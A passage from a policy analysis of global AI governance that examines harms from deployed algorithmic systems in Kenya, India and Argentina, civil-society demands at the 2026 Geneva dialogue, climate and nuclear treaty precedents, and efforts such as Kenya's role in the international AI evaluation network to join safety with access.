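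A made-up example shows the flaw. Suppose two households have the same kind of toilet and radio, but one earns 5,000 shillings a month and the other 15,000. The model predicts 10,000 for both, so the poorer household pays twice what it should and the richer one pays too little. According to iAfrica, the investigation found that the real model appeared to overcharge more than half of poor households. It predicted that two farmers earned twice their actual income.

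The government knew about the problem before launch. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues obtained a report in which consultants called the system "inequitable", partly because its training survey included too few of the poorest households. The consultants' adjustments made predictions for low-income households only 7% more accurate. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, said the government chose to assess wealthy people correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who paid too little would never complain, while a poor person who paid too much would appeal. Florence Atieno, who had struggled to pay while pregnant, did appeal, but she received a refusal with no reason given.

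The authority released details of the system only after a complaint to Kenya's Ombudsman. Two days after the investigation came out, Nyambura (2026) reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority maintains the system is equitable and protects low-income households.

AI is only part of the problem, because guessing income from possessions seems to work badly in general. iAfrica reports that a researcher named Kidd tested schemes similar to Kenya's in Indonesia and Rwanda and found error rates of 82% and 90% in identifying the intended recipients. Machine learning let Kenya use this method on its whole population.

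### Food rations in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses a platform called Samagra Vedika, which combines government databases to judge who qualifies for welfare. In January 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the platform had cut off eligible people. The Pulitzer Center's version describes Maher Bee, who lost subsidised grain because the system wrongly recorded her family as owning a car. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that more than 15,000 people were wrongly denied food. One of them, Bismillah Bee, had waited over seven years for her rations, and when officials accepted the error, they found another reason to refuse her.

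A senior Telangana official replied that the old in-person checks were opaque and led to corruption. The comparison is fair, because a corrupt official can also deny someone food, but it doesn't excuse a system whose mistakes take years to correct.

The activist SQ Masood took Telangana to court, and in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to carry out field checks on every cancelled ration card. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* gives the number as 2.1 million, while The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* gives 1.9 million. Many of those cancellations may have been correct. The order didn't end the use of the platform, and the state later used it again to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

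### Surveillance and data labelling

Samagra Vedika also holds profiles of the state's 30 million residents, which critics say could enable mass surveillance. Live facial recognition has already led to harm in Buenos Aires, where the city began using it in 2019 to find fugitives. Police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because someone had entered his identity number in place of that of a suspect with the same name. The software had matched his face correctly, so an accuracy test would have counted his arrest as a success. Civil-society groups challenged the system, and a judge ruled it unconstitutional in September 2022.

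Building AI can also harm the people who do the work. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling disturbing text, including descriptions of child sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to make ChatGPT less toxic, but the work harmed the labellers. The contractor, Sama, ended the work early. Mago and Tewari's *Insights Document* calls data labelling a "critical but under-protected" part of the AI industry and asks for fair pay and social protection.

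The evidence on credit is weaker. Orembo mentions scoring systems that exclude informal workers, but doesn't name a lender or a borrower.

### What cases can and can't establish

| Case | What the evidence establishes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Medical translation into Amharic and Tigrinya | A widely used tool makes dangerous errors | How often patients act on them |
| Health insurance in Kenya | The design overcharges poor households | How many people went without treatment as a result |
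| Food rations in Telangana | False records cost eligible people their food | The error rate across all cancelled cards |
| Facial recognition in Buenos Aires | A wrong record can put an innocent man in jail | How many other people it affected |
| Data labelling in Nairobi | Workers on one contract did disturbing work for low pay | How typical the contract was |

A good case report can prove that a harm happens and explain how, which is often enough to fix it. Telangana could correct its car records without knowing the exact error rate. But journalists look for the worst cases, so a collection of these cases can make a system seem worse than it is, and can also miss most of the damage. In Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), David Nolan says the opacity of such systems makes them extremely hard to investigate.

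Surveys are better at showing how common a harm is. The UN Scientific Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Survey figures can still be misread. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* reports that more than 30% of Indians whose biometric identity check failed at a ration shop received no food. This percentage leaves out people whose check succeeded.

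Neither cases nor surveys can show whether present harms matter more than severe risks. For example, thousands of wrongly cancelled ration cards are a strong reason to repair a welfare system, but they don't make an engineered epidemic less likely.

The cases also show less about frontier testing than Orembo's argument might suggest. A model could pass every frontier test and still mistranslate a prescription, but those tests don't cover systems like Google Translate, Kenya's income model or Telangana's database. Frontier tests didn't fail in these cases, and nobody was required to run a different kind of test.

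### What civil society asked for in Geneva

On 3 July 2026, three days before the Global Dialogue, two coalitions of Southern organisations, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a joint statement with five demands. CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) gives the full text:

- End "AI extractivism", meaning AI that relies on the South's labour, minerals, land and water while others take most of the profit.
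- Apply common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate-law principle that richer and more responsible states owe more.
- Hold companies to account, including through a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations.
- Govern data in a way that respects communities' rights and each country's development needs.
- Build public computing facilities that researchers in developing countries can use.

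Much of this would suit the G77, especially the demands for money and computing power. The Global Digital Justice Forum's May submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), even recommends building on the BRICS leaders' statement and its emphasis on development sovereignty.

But the coalitions also want a global moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring and spyware. Banning sales would mostly affect companies, while banning use would require police forces and ministries in the South to switch systems off. The statement also blames Chinese companies alongside American ones for concentrating power, a criticism that WAICO's founding governments have reason not to make.

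Human rights are the main point of disagreement. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. After the meeting, five civil-society coalitions, including the two that wrote the joint statement, asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Forus' *Power, rights and AI* reports that groups including Data Privacy Brasil and Derechos Digitales want public procurement of AI to meet existing human rights obligations from the start.

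The Forum endorses development sovereignty but also wants UN human rights bodies to monitor AI after deployment. These positions are hard to combine. The BRICS leaders invoked sovereignty partly to limit outside interference, so a government could use the same principle to stop those bodies from monitoring AI in its welfare system.

These organisations do not oppose the frontier-risk agenda. The five coalitions' list of possible bans includes AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats, alongside biometric mass surveillance. The Forum rejects voluntary safety commitments and wants a precautionary approach to both developing and deploying AI. As a stated position, that is stricter than anything the G77 has requested. But a coalition can easily make such demands, since it doesn't have to find the money or explain a delayed hospital project to voters.

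### Do extreme risks take attention from present victims?

Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* warns that narrow approaches to safety could entrench global inequities. Drawing on meetings across four continents, Mago and Tewari take the more moderate position that work on existential risk needs to be "complemented" by work on immediate harms.

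Time and money are limited, so displacement is plausible. Proving it would require identifying a grant that a funder moved from welfare audits to frontier testing, or officials whom a ministry reassigned. None of these organisations cites such a case. The Forum comes closest, claiming that "the narrative power of Big AI" crowds out local projects, but it gives no figures and is objecting to how companies promote their technology, not to safety research.

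Large-scale displacement is unlikely in the Global South because development projects there get far more money than either kind of safety work. India's safety budget, for example, was only 0.2% of its AI programme. The co-chairs' points of convergence at the Global Dialogue also did not include frontier models. Displacement is more plausible inside northern safety institutes, whose specialists could have spent some of their time on deployed systems.

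Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications made a broader complaint in Geneva, saying that governments were still trying to get digital governance right when they came under pressure to "leapfrog" into AI governance (APC, 2026). If he is right, AI may be taking attention from older problems such as unreliable identity databases.

The opposing argument is that the same weak institutions make both kinds of harm worse. AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) connects malicious use, malfunctions and wider social risks to fragile institutions and limited infrastructure. Kenya's insurance system supports this view. The government ignored its consultants, and the authority hid how the model worked until the Ombudsman intervened. Officials who ignore advice and hide information about an income formula may well do the same when warned about a dangerous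 AI agent. Yet President Ruto, who introduced the insurance system with a promise that "no Kenyan will be left behind", endorsed independent evaluation of frontier models in September 2026.

Stronger institutions would help only up to a point. An Ombudsman who can force disclosure is useful against both kinds of harm, but some institutions address only one, such as an appeals office for insurance premiums or a biosecurity laboratory for pathogens.

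A very broad definition of safety creates another difficulty, because testers need to know what counts as failure. The joint statement calls for AI to rest on a global minimum standard that includes "planetary flourishing", and no laboratory could determine whether a model meets it. But a definition can cover present harms and still be testable. The five coalitions also ask for mandatory performance thresholds for different groups of people wherever hospitals, courts or welfare offices use AI. If Kenya had required that its model overcharge no more than one poor household in ten, the model would have failed before launch, assuming the reporters' reconstruction is right.

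## Climate and nuclear precedents

Before the Geneva Dialogue, Southern organisations issued a joint statement with five demands. One of them, common but differentiated responsibilities, comes from climate law. Ministries that negotiate on AI also negotiate on climate and nuclear technology. In both fields, richer or better-armed countries have asked the rest to accept limits in return for money or technology. A diplomat from Nairobi or Delhi can compare an offer of AI safety combined with help to those two earlier offers.

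### A shared duty and an unequal bill

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, all countries should protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they caused most past emissions and can better afford to act. At the time, both reasons applied to the same countries, and the convention listed them by name. Five years later, the Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for the countries on that list and none for the rest. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because China and India had no targets. Within a decade of the protocol's adoption, China was emitting more than any other country.

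India defended the principle at the Paris climate conference in 2015. Narendra Modi argued that rich countries should make ambitious cuts because they bore historical responsibility and had "the most room" to make them. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) says that India and its supporters made a big difference to the final agreement. This gives India slightly too much credit. The principle was already 23 years old, and although it survived, negotiators weakened it by adding a reference to "different national circumstances" and expecting every country to submit a plan. At the last minute, the United States also insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence about rich countries' targets, which turned a legal duty into an expectation.

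Developing countries also expected money for climate action. In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year from public and private sources for this purpose by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached the target in 2022.

| Year | Climate finance (billion US dollars) | Compared with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | 16.7 short |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 10.4 short |
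| 2022 | 115.9 | 15.9 over |

By the OECD's count, climate finance over the three years fell $11.2 billion, or about 4%, short of the promised total. The OECD's method is generous. More than two-thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counts at face value although the borrowers have to repay them. The charity Oxfam, which counts grants and the benefit of below-market interest rates on loans, valued that year's finance at no more than $35 billion. Borrowing and lending governments can therefore sincerely disagree about whether rich countries kept their promise.

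### Pledged and paid

The record is worse for loss and damage, meaning climate harm that a country can no longer prevent or adapt to. Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for it and launched it a year later. All contributions are voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports about $661 million in initial pledges and only $144 million in new ones over the next two years. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* gives the later totals in the table, and Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead* compares the first round of grants with the requests.

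| Loss and damage fund | Million US dollars |
|---|---|
| Requests for the first round of grants | Up to 3,000 |
| Pledged by 2026 | 822 |
| Paid by 2026 | 448 |
| Available for the first round | 250 |

Developing countries wanted the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 to call on developed countries for substantial new contributions to the loss and damage fund. The EU, Canada, Britain and New Zealand opposed giving the fund any new guidance. The final text dropped even a mention of "adequate and predictable" resources, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), a report for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. After floods in Nepal and China that August, the fund had provisionally set aside an extra $21.6 million.

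The Adaptation Fund, an older UN climate fund, did no better at the same conference. It raised $50.2 million, a sixth of its $300 million yearly target, which it had also missed in each of the previous three years (Thwaites, 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*). Britain and France, which hosted the AI summits at Bletchley and in Paris, were among the wealthy countries that pledged nothing (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*).

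Donors also complain, reasonably, that the 1992 list of developed countries has barely changed, so China, Singapore and the Gulf states have no duty to pay, although the United Arab Emirates volunteered $100 million for loss and damage. Only "particularly vulnerable" countries qualify for the loss and damage fund, and governments still haven't agreed which ones those are, according to allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* (2026). An AI fund would raise this question immediately, because Singapore and the Emirates belong to the G77 but lead the world in AI use.

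Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in Antalya that every pledge of finance should specify "how much, by when, on what terms". The proposed UN fund for AI capacity has a target of $3 billion but relies on voluntary contributions. If it attracted the same sums as the loss and damage fund, it would have 27% of its target in pledges and 15% in cash.

### Climate language in AI politics

In September 2026 António Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice in dealing with both, according to Dunya News. His argument was about fairness. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) bases the case for including more states mainly on effectiveness, because people who want to misuse AI can move to a country without rules, or pretend to be in one. This argument gives rich countries a selfish reason to include poor ones, so it may survive a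 change of government better than an appeal to justice.

Guterres has also applied the language of burden-sharing to AI companies, telling them in June that there must be "no more shifting the burden onto those least able to bear it" (St. John, 2026, *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*). He wanted the companies to publish their environmental impact and to run on renewable electricity by 2030. He went further on fossil fuels, saying in Antalya that differentiated responsibilities "must apply" and that those who had profited most from these fuels should help pay for the damage (Hong, 2026, *UN secretary-general calls for climate justice compact*).

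The Southern organisations' joint statement comes closer to applying that rule to AI, since its demands together amount to a call for those who profit from AI to pay for capacity elsewhere. In a related proposal, the China-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends differentiated responsibilities for AI, modelled on climate law.

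Ability to pay, one half of the climate principle, applies to AI much as it does to climate. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) uses it this way, linking the principle to poorer states' limited means to provide health care and social security. Past responsibility, the other half, is harder to apply. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and governments have emissions records going back more than a century. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI, and profit is a poor substitute because a company can earn a great deal from a harmless product. The principle would also be awkward for China, which counts as a developing country in climate law but would rank first or second on any list of countries responsible for the most powerful AI systems.

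### When the money arrived

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an environmental precedent besides climate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's financial help and technology transfer with making cooperation attractive to developing countries.

India and China did not join the Montreal Protocol when it was agreed in 1987. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments added a fund to cover the additional cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had made development a condition of agreement, and they joined after the other side met it. This is much better evidence that such a bargain can work than the UN's AI negotiations provide, because countries that joined the protocol accepted binding limits on their own industries.

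But the bargain was unusually easy to reach. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and a refrigerator that uses a substitute keeps food just as cold. A developing country that gave up a dangerous frontier model might have no equally good replacement.

### The nuclear bargain and India's refusal

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Three of its articles contain the bargain:

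- Article II: all other members agree never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article IV: all members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can should share equipment, materials and knowledge.
- Article VI: members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. In practice this duty falls mainly on the five armed states.

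Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors can therefore check whether these members are keeping their Article II promise not to acquire such weapons. Article VI, which commits members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Brazil would plainly break the treaty if it built a bomb, but it is much harder to show that a nuclear power has negotiated in bad faith for fifty years.

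India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it, because it considered the treaty discriminatory. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb in 1964, while India never could. India would also have had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states did not have to do. In 1998, shortly before he became foreign minister, Jaswant Singh called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India also had a strategic interest in refusing, because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

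In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had not broken it, but the test showed how civilian nuclear assistance could lead to a weapon. Supplier countries began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 they published common export rules. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the suppliers began to require buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. They also agreed to control many goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

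These rules affected India long before 1992. American companies had built the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, but a 1978 US law imposed a similar inspection condition and led to the end of American fuel supplies. Developing countries inside the NPT complained instead that they had given up weapons in return for access to peaceful technology, yet a group of exporters that most of them did not belong to decided how much access they got.

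The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in September 2008 at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer ties with India to balance China. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its voluntary halt on testing. It did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons. Pakistan sought a similar exemption but did not get one.

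India and Pakistan have long experience of suppliers withholding technology. At the Security Council, India objected in 2025 to restrictions on AI for developmental uses, and Pakistan warned in 2026 that pacing must not become gatekeeping. India's objection closely resembles Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The resemblance doesn't prove that nuclear history caused either position, because current American chip rules could lead a diplomat to the same view.

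### How AI proposals use the nuclear case

AI researchers and companies cite this history. In 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an AI body similar to the IAEA, and Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several adapt the NPT's exchange of restraint for benefits. "Chips for Peace", for instance, would have member countries regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stay outside. Another proposal, "NPT+", combines limited proliferation of advanced AI with rules on its use and benefit-sharing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a call for a "Grand Bargain" that would begin with US-China talks and create an international AI agency by 2028.

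A negotiator from a country outside the leading group might notice that the leading countries would have the first say. Hatz reports the criticism that such plans rely on a club of advanced states and could deepen global divisions, a charge also made against the nuclear regime. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a broad AI agreement could offer global representation while giving permanent seats or "extra decision-making power" to countries that lead in AI expertise. This may be realistic, since the United States and China are unlikely to accept inspections from a body they can't influence. But it would also write a temporary technical lead into the voting rules, much as the NPT used a 1967 cut-off date to fix which countries count as nuclear-weapon states.

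In 1946 the United States offered, through the Baruch Plan, to hand control of nuclear technology to an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the superpowers' shared interest did more to make the NPT possible than the appeal of what they offered other countries.

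### Broken promises or slower proliferation

Critics of the nuclear order point to Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 1995 members extended the NPT indefinitely, so countries without weapons lost the option of letting it lapse. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, won commitments on disarmament at the treaty's review conferences, but the treaty's text has never changed, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Abungu, Malonza and Adan therefore overstate the movement's influence when they argue that it "significantly democratized"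 the treaty through these conferences.

Defenders of the NPT point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although other causes, such as American protection of Germany and Japan, also kept the number down. South Africa dismantled its weapons and opened its sites to inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for AI because they combine binding duties with independent verification. Inspections can fail, as they did in Iraq before 1991. But the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, which *Governing dual-use technologies* says allowed violations.

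Both accounts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are largely true because they concern different articles. Articles II and III, which bar non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons and subject them to inspections, worked fairly well. Article VI, which commits all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations, worked badly. An official from a country that renounced nuclear weapons in 1970 can value the inspections and still feel cheated over disarmament.

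Most developing countries also supported nuclear limits despite resenting the two-class order. Latin American governments agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them developing, voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. They wanted stricter rules that would also bind the nuclear powers. A government that complains of gatekeeping in AI may likewise want limits on the leading companies, so its complaint does not mean it opposes safety.

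### Where the analogies hold

| Question | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | Nearly every country, in very unequal amounts | A few governments | A few developers build the models, but many people could misuse them |
| Can outsiders verify use? | Mostly, from fuel records and satellites | Largely, by tracking nuclear material, though secret sites can escape notice | Partly for large data centres; poorly for a model on a private server |
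| Can others copy the technology? | Yes, and copying solar panels helps everyone | Slowly, because bomb material is hard to make | A leaked model copies almost free of charge; training a new one is very expensive |
| Can benefits and dangers be separated? | Increasingly, as clean energy gets cheaper | Partly, but the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Easily for many narrow systems; poorly for general ones |

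No other column matches the AI column throughout. AI looks most like nuclear technology when a developer is training a frontier model, because training requires scarce equipment in large buildings. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, therefore want to govern advanced chips much as governments control uranium. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a finished model has no direct nuclear parallel. Once a model's weights are public, chip controls do little to stop people from running it.

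The last row matters most for a bargain over access. A company can let a clinic in Lusaka use a powerful model online without handing over the weights, which makes sharing the benefits of AI safer than exporting a reactor that makes plutonium. But the company can also end the service, much as the United States stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur. Online access therefore recreates the dependence that India objected to, unless the supplier has signed a contract or treaty that it can't easily leave.

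Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. When the United States signs an arms treaty, it makes promises about weapons it owns. To make similar promises about AI, it would first have to pass laws that bind its companies.

### Motives and forecasts

The nuclear and climate precedents offer some evidence on whether development language is sincere. India objected to unequal technology rules in 1968, long before it had AI companies to protect or American AI chips to buy, so its current AI interests can't have created the objection. But the objection has also served India's interests. India condemned the two-class nuclear order, accepted an exemption that left that order in place, and later applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At the Paris climate talks, it defended climate justice while depending heavily on coal. Its officials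 probably believed what they said and also knew what India stood to gain.

In 2023, Abungu, Malonza and Adan used such cases to forecast that developing countries might support weaker international rules if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their growth. Nigeria's dismissal of "paranoia" in 2026 fits this forecast, but Kenya and South Africa endorsed mandatory testing in the same month. The researchers also advised including developing countries from the start, since having to fight for a voice would make them suspicious. Later complaints about exclusion are consistent with this but don't test it, because nobody tried early inclusion.

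A more basic problem with forecasting from history is that the world negotiated nuclear control only once, and nobody can know how many countries would have built a bomb without the NPT. The treaty also came 23 years after Hiroshima, when every government knew what the weapon did. Governments still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and the technology may change greatly during a single round of talks. The choice of precedent also often determines the forecast. Someone who starts from the Montreal Protocol will expect money to bring India into an AI agreement, while someone who starts from India's 1974 nuclear test will expect shared technology to end up in a weapon.

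## Attempts to join safety with access

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after other governments had included funding for compliance in the same agreement as the obligations. Attempts to join AI safety with access have mostly offered something cheaper, such as a place among testers, shared tests or advice. Kenya is involved in many of these attempts, so its experience is a good guide to what they deliver.

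### Kenya's seat among the testers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings together government bodies that study how to test advanced models. Kenya was a founding member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, has called Kenya the only member from the Global South. That overlooks Singapore, which belongs to the G77, but Kenya is the only member of the network that isn't rich.

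The network, too, has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of practices for automated tests. In July 2026 the network finished its first guide for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Part of the guide covers elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. A tester who gives an AI agent poor tools may conclude that it can't break into a server, when a hacker using it with better tools would succeed.

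Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on related questions. AISI does not list Kenya as an author. Kenya may well have contributed to the joint guide, but it has few resources of its own to contribute. Most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

Membership takes some Kenyan officials' time, and anyone can read the published guidance without joining. Membership is more valuable for what members don't publish. Canada's paper argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold tests for dangerous biology and details of successful jailbreaks. If members share such material with one another, Kenya could learn of a danger that Ghana, as a non-member, would not hear about.

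Some critics fear that Southern institutes will only apply tests designed in the North. The fear is reasonable, because the United States founded the network and Britain coordinates it. Where a test was designed matters little when it measures whether a model can help make a pathogen, since the biology is the same in Nairobi and London, but it matters much more for a hospital chatbot. Singapore's paper is encouraging on this point because it explains how to test a whole system in realistic conditions with representative data, which is close to what Orembo and other African critics want. The French paper advises evaluators with little money to start by identifying the decision a test should inform, which a Kenyan ministry with two evaluators could do immediately.

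### A Southern network and two commons

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its founders are research and civil-society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in Goa, a centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, as Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records. She announced five projects for the first year:

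- tests of how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools help doctors

All five deal with deployment risk. They could also widen access, because a ministry that can check a product has less reason to delay buying it. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests should catch. In some local languages, the phrase a woman in labour uses to say that her waters have broken literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency.

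Testing AI models in all of Africa's languages would be expensive. The continent has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a network that builds language tools, works on 50. If a useful test needs 500 questions and a specialist charges $20 to write and check each one, testing one subject in one language would cost $10,000. Covering health, farming and law in Masakhane's 50 languages would cost $1.5 million, and covering the same subjects in 2,000 languages would cost $60 million. Ministries could reuse the questions, but someone would have to mark each new model's answers.

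Microsoft promised infrastructure and data to the network, but Digital Watch reported no sum. The five projects run until early 2027, so they are not yet overdue. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate. His concern is reasonable because the same few specialists could end up attending every network's meetings.

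The summit also produced a proposal for an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tests and methods for the Global South. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues still described it as the working group's proposal. The summit did launch the similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, which collects successful uses of AI and lists what each one needs to work elsewhere. One example is a transcription tool from Indian courts that African courts are now piloting.

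The collection of success stories therefore progressed further than the collection of safety tests. This is modest evidence that a development-first narrative affects what governments build as well as what they say, although success stories are also much easier to gather. Singh and colleagues, who helped with the Impact Commons, suggest adding AI projects that failed or hurt their users. That would be a cheap way to get part of a safety commons, if ministries were willing to report their own failures.

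A shared store of tests has a more awkward problem, because a developer who can read the questions can train a model to score well on them without making it safer. A list of Tigrinya phrases that defeat a model's safeguards would also be useful to criminals. The store would therefore need a public part for teaching and a restricted part for testing. Someone would have to decide which governments could see the restricted part, which would repeat the gatekeeping problem on a smaller scale.

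### One institute for a continent

In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African safety institute, which would let small countries share specialists they can't each afford. If it employed 25 people at $80,000 a year each and spent $1 million on computing and local data, the total of $3 million would cost the African Union's 55 members about $55,000 each. That total is one twenty-thousandth of the planned Africa AI fund's fundraising target, so cost would be a poor reason for governments not to create the institute.

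Enforcement authority is harder to arrange. Southeast Asian governments set up an AI Safety Network in 2025, while Malaysia chaired the regional bloc ASEAN. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said in New Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He was also still asking for lasting political support, skills and resources. The African Union would face the same problem with more members and weaker powers. Its institute could tell 55 governments that a model had failed a test, but each government would decide for itself whether to keep using the model.

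Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa, has already launched its own AI standards centre to help African businesses use AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A centre like this could become a branch of a continental institute, or one of a dozen small centres competing for the same donors.

### Advice on what to adapt

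The UN Scientific Panel advises countries to adapt existing models, which is the cheapest way to join safety with access. In its November 2026 brief, the Panel also asks countries to test the models in local languages and dialects before public services use them, as Boechat reports. The Panel found that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French.

The Panel's advice is good, but it needs people to carry it out. Universities are a sensible place to look for testers who speak the relevant languages. Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology in Kenya was among the founders of a UN-supported network for AI capacity that began in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the university. Some governments had started adapting models before the Panel published anything, which shows that its advice is practical. In September, Morocco and the French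 company Mistral announced tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija.

### Safety in return for something

In a real bargain, a single text would commit a state to a safety duty and give it computing power, models or money in return. In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, days after the company had named Kenya in a threat report. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. The declaration therefore covers both safety and access, but joint declarations normally create no legal duties, so it is closer to a statement of goodwill than to a bargain.

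Kenya was also working with Britain, Australia and others on a declaration on AI safety, with particular attention to children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Its programme with France, by contrast, is mostly about access. *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the programme supports AI clusters in six countries and sets aside €1.9 million for African language models. That sum would not pay for a frontier model but could pay to adapt several smaller ones.

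Kenya is thus making safety agreements and access agreements separately. This may suit it better than formally trading one for the other, because a dispute over one agreement need not end the others. The risk is that much depends on one official, Thigo, who represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting, spoke at the launch in New Delhi and announced the work with Britain and Australia.

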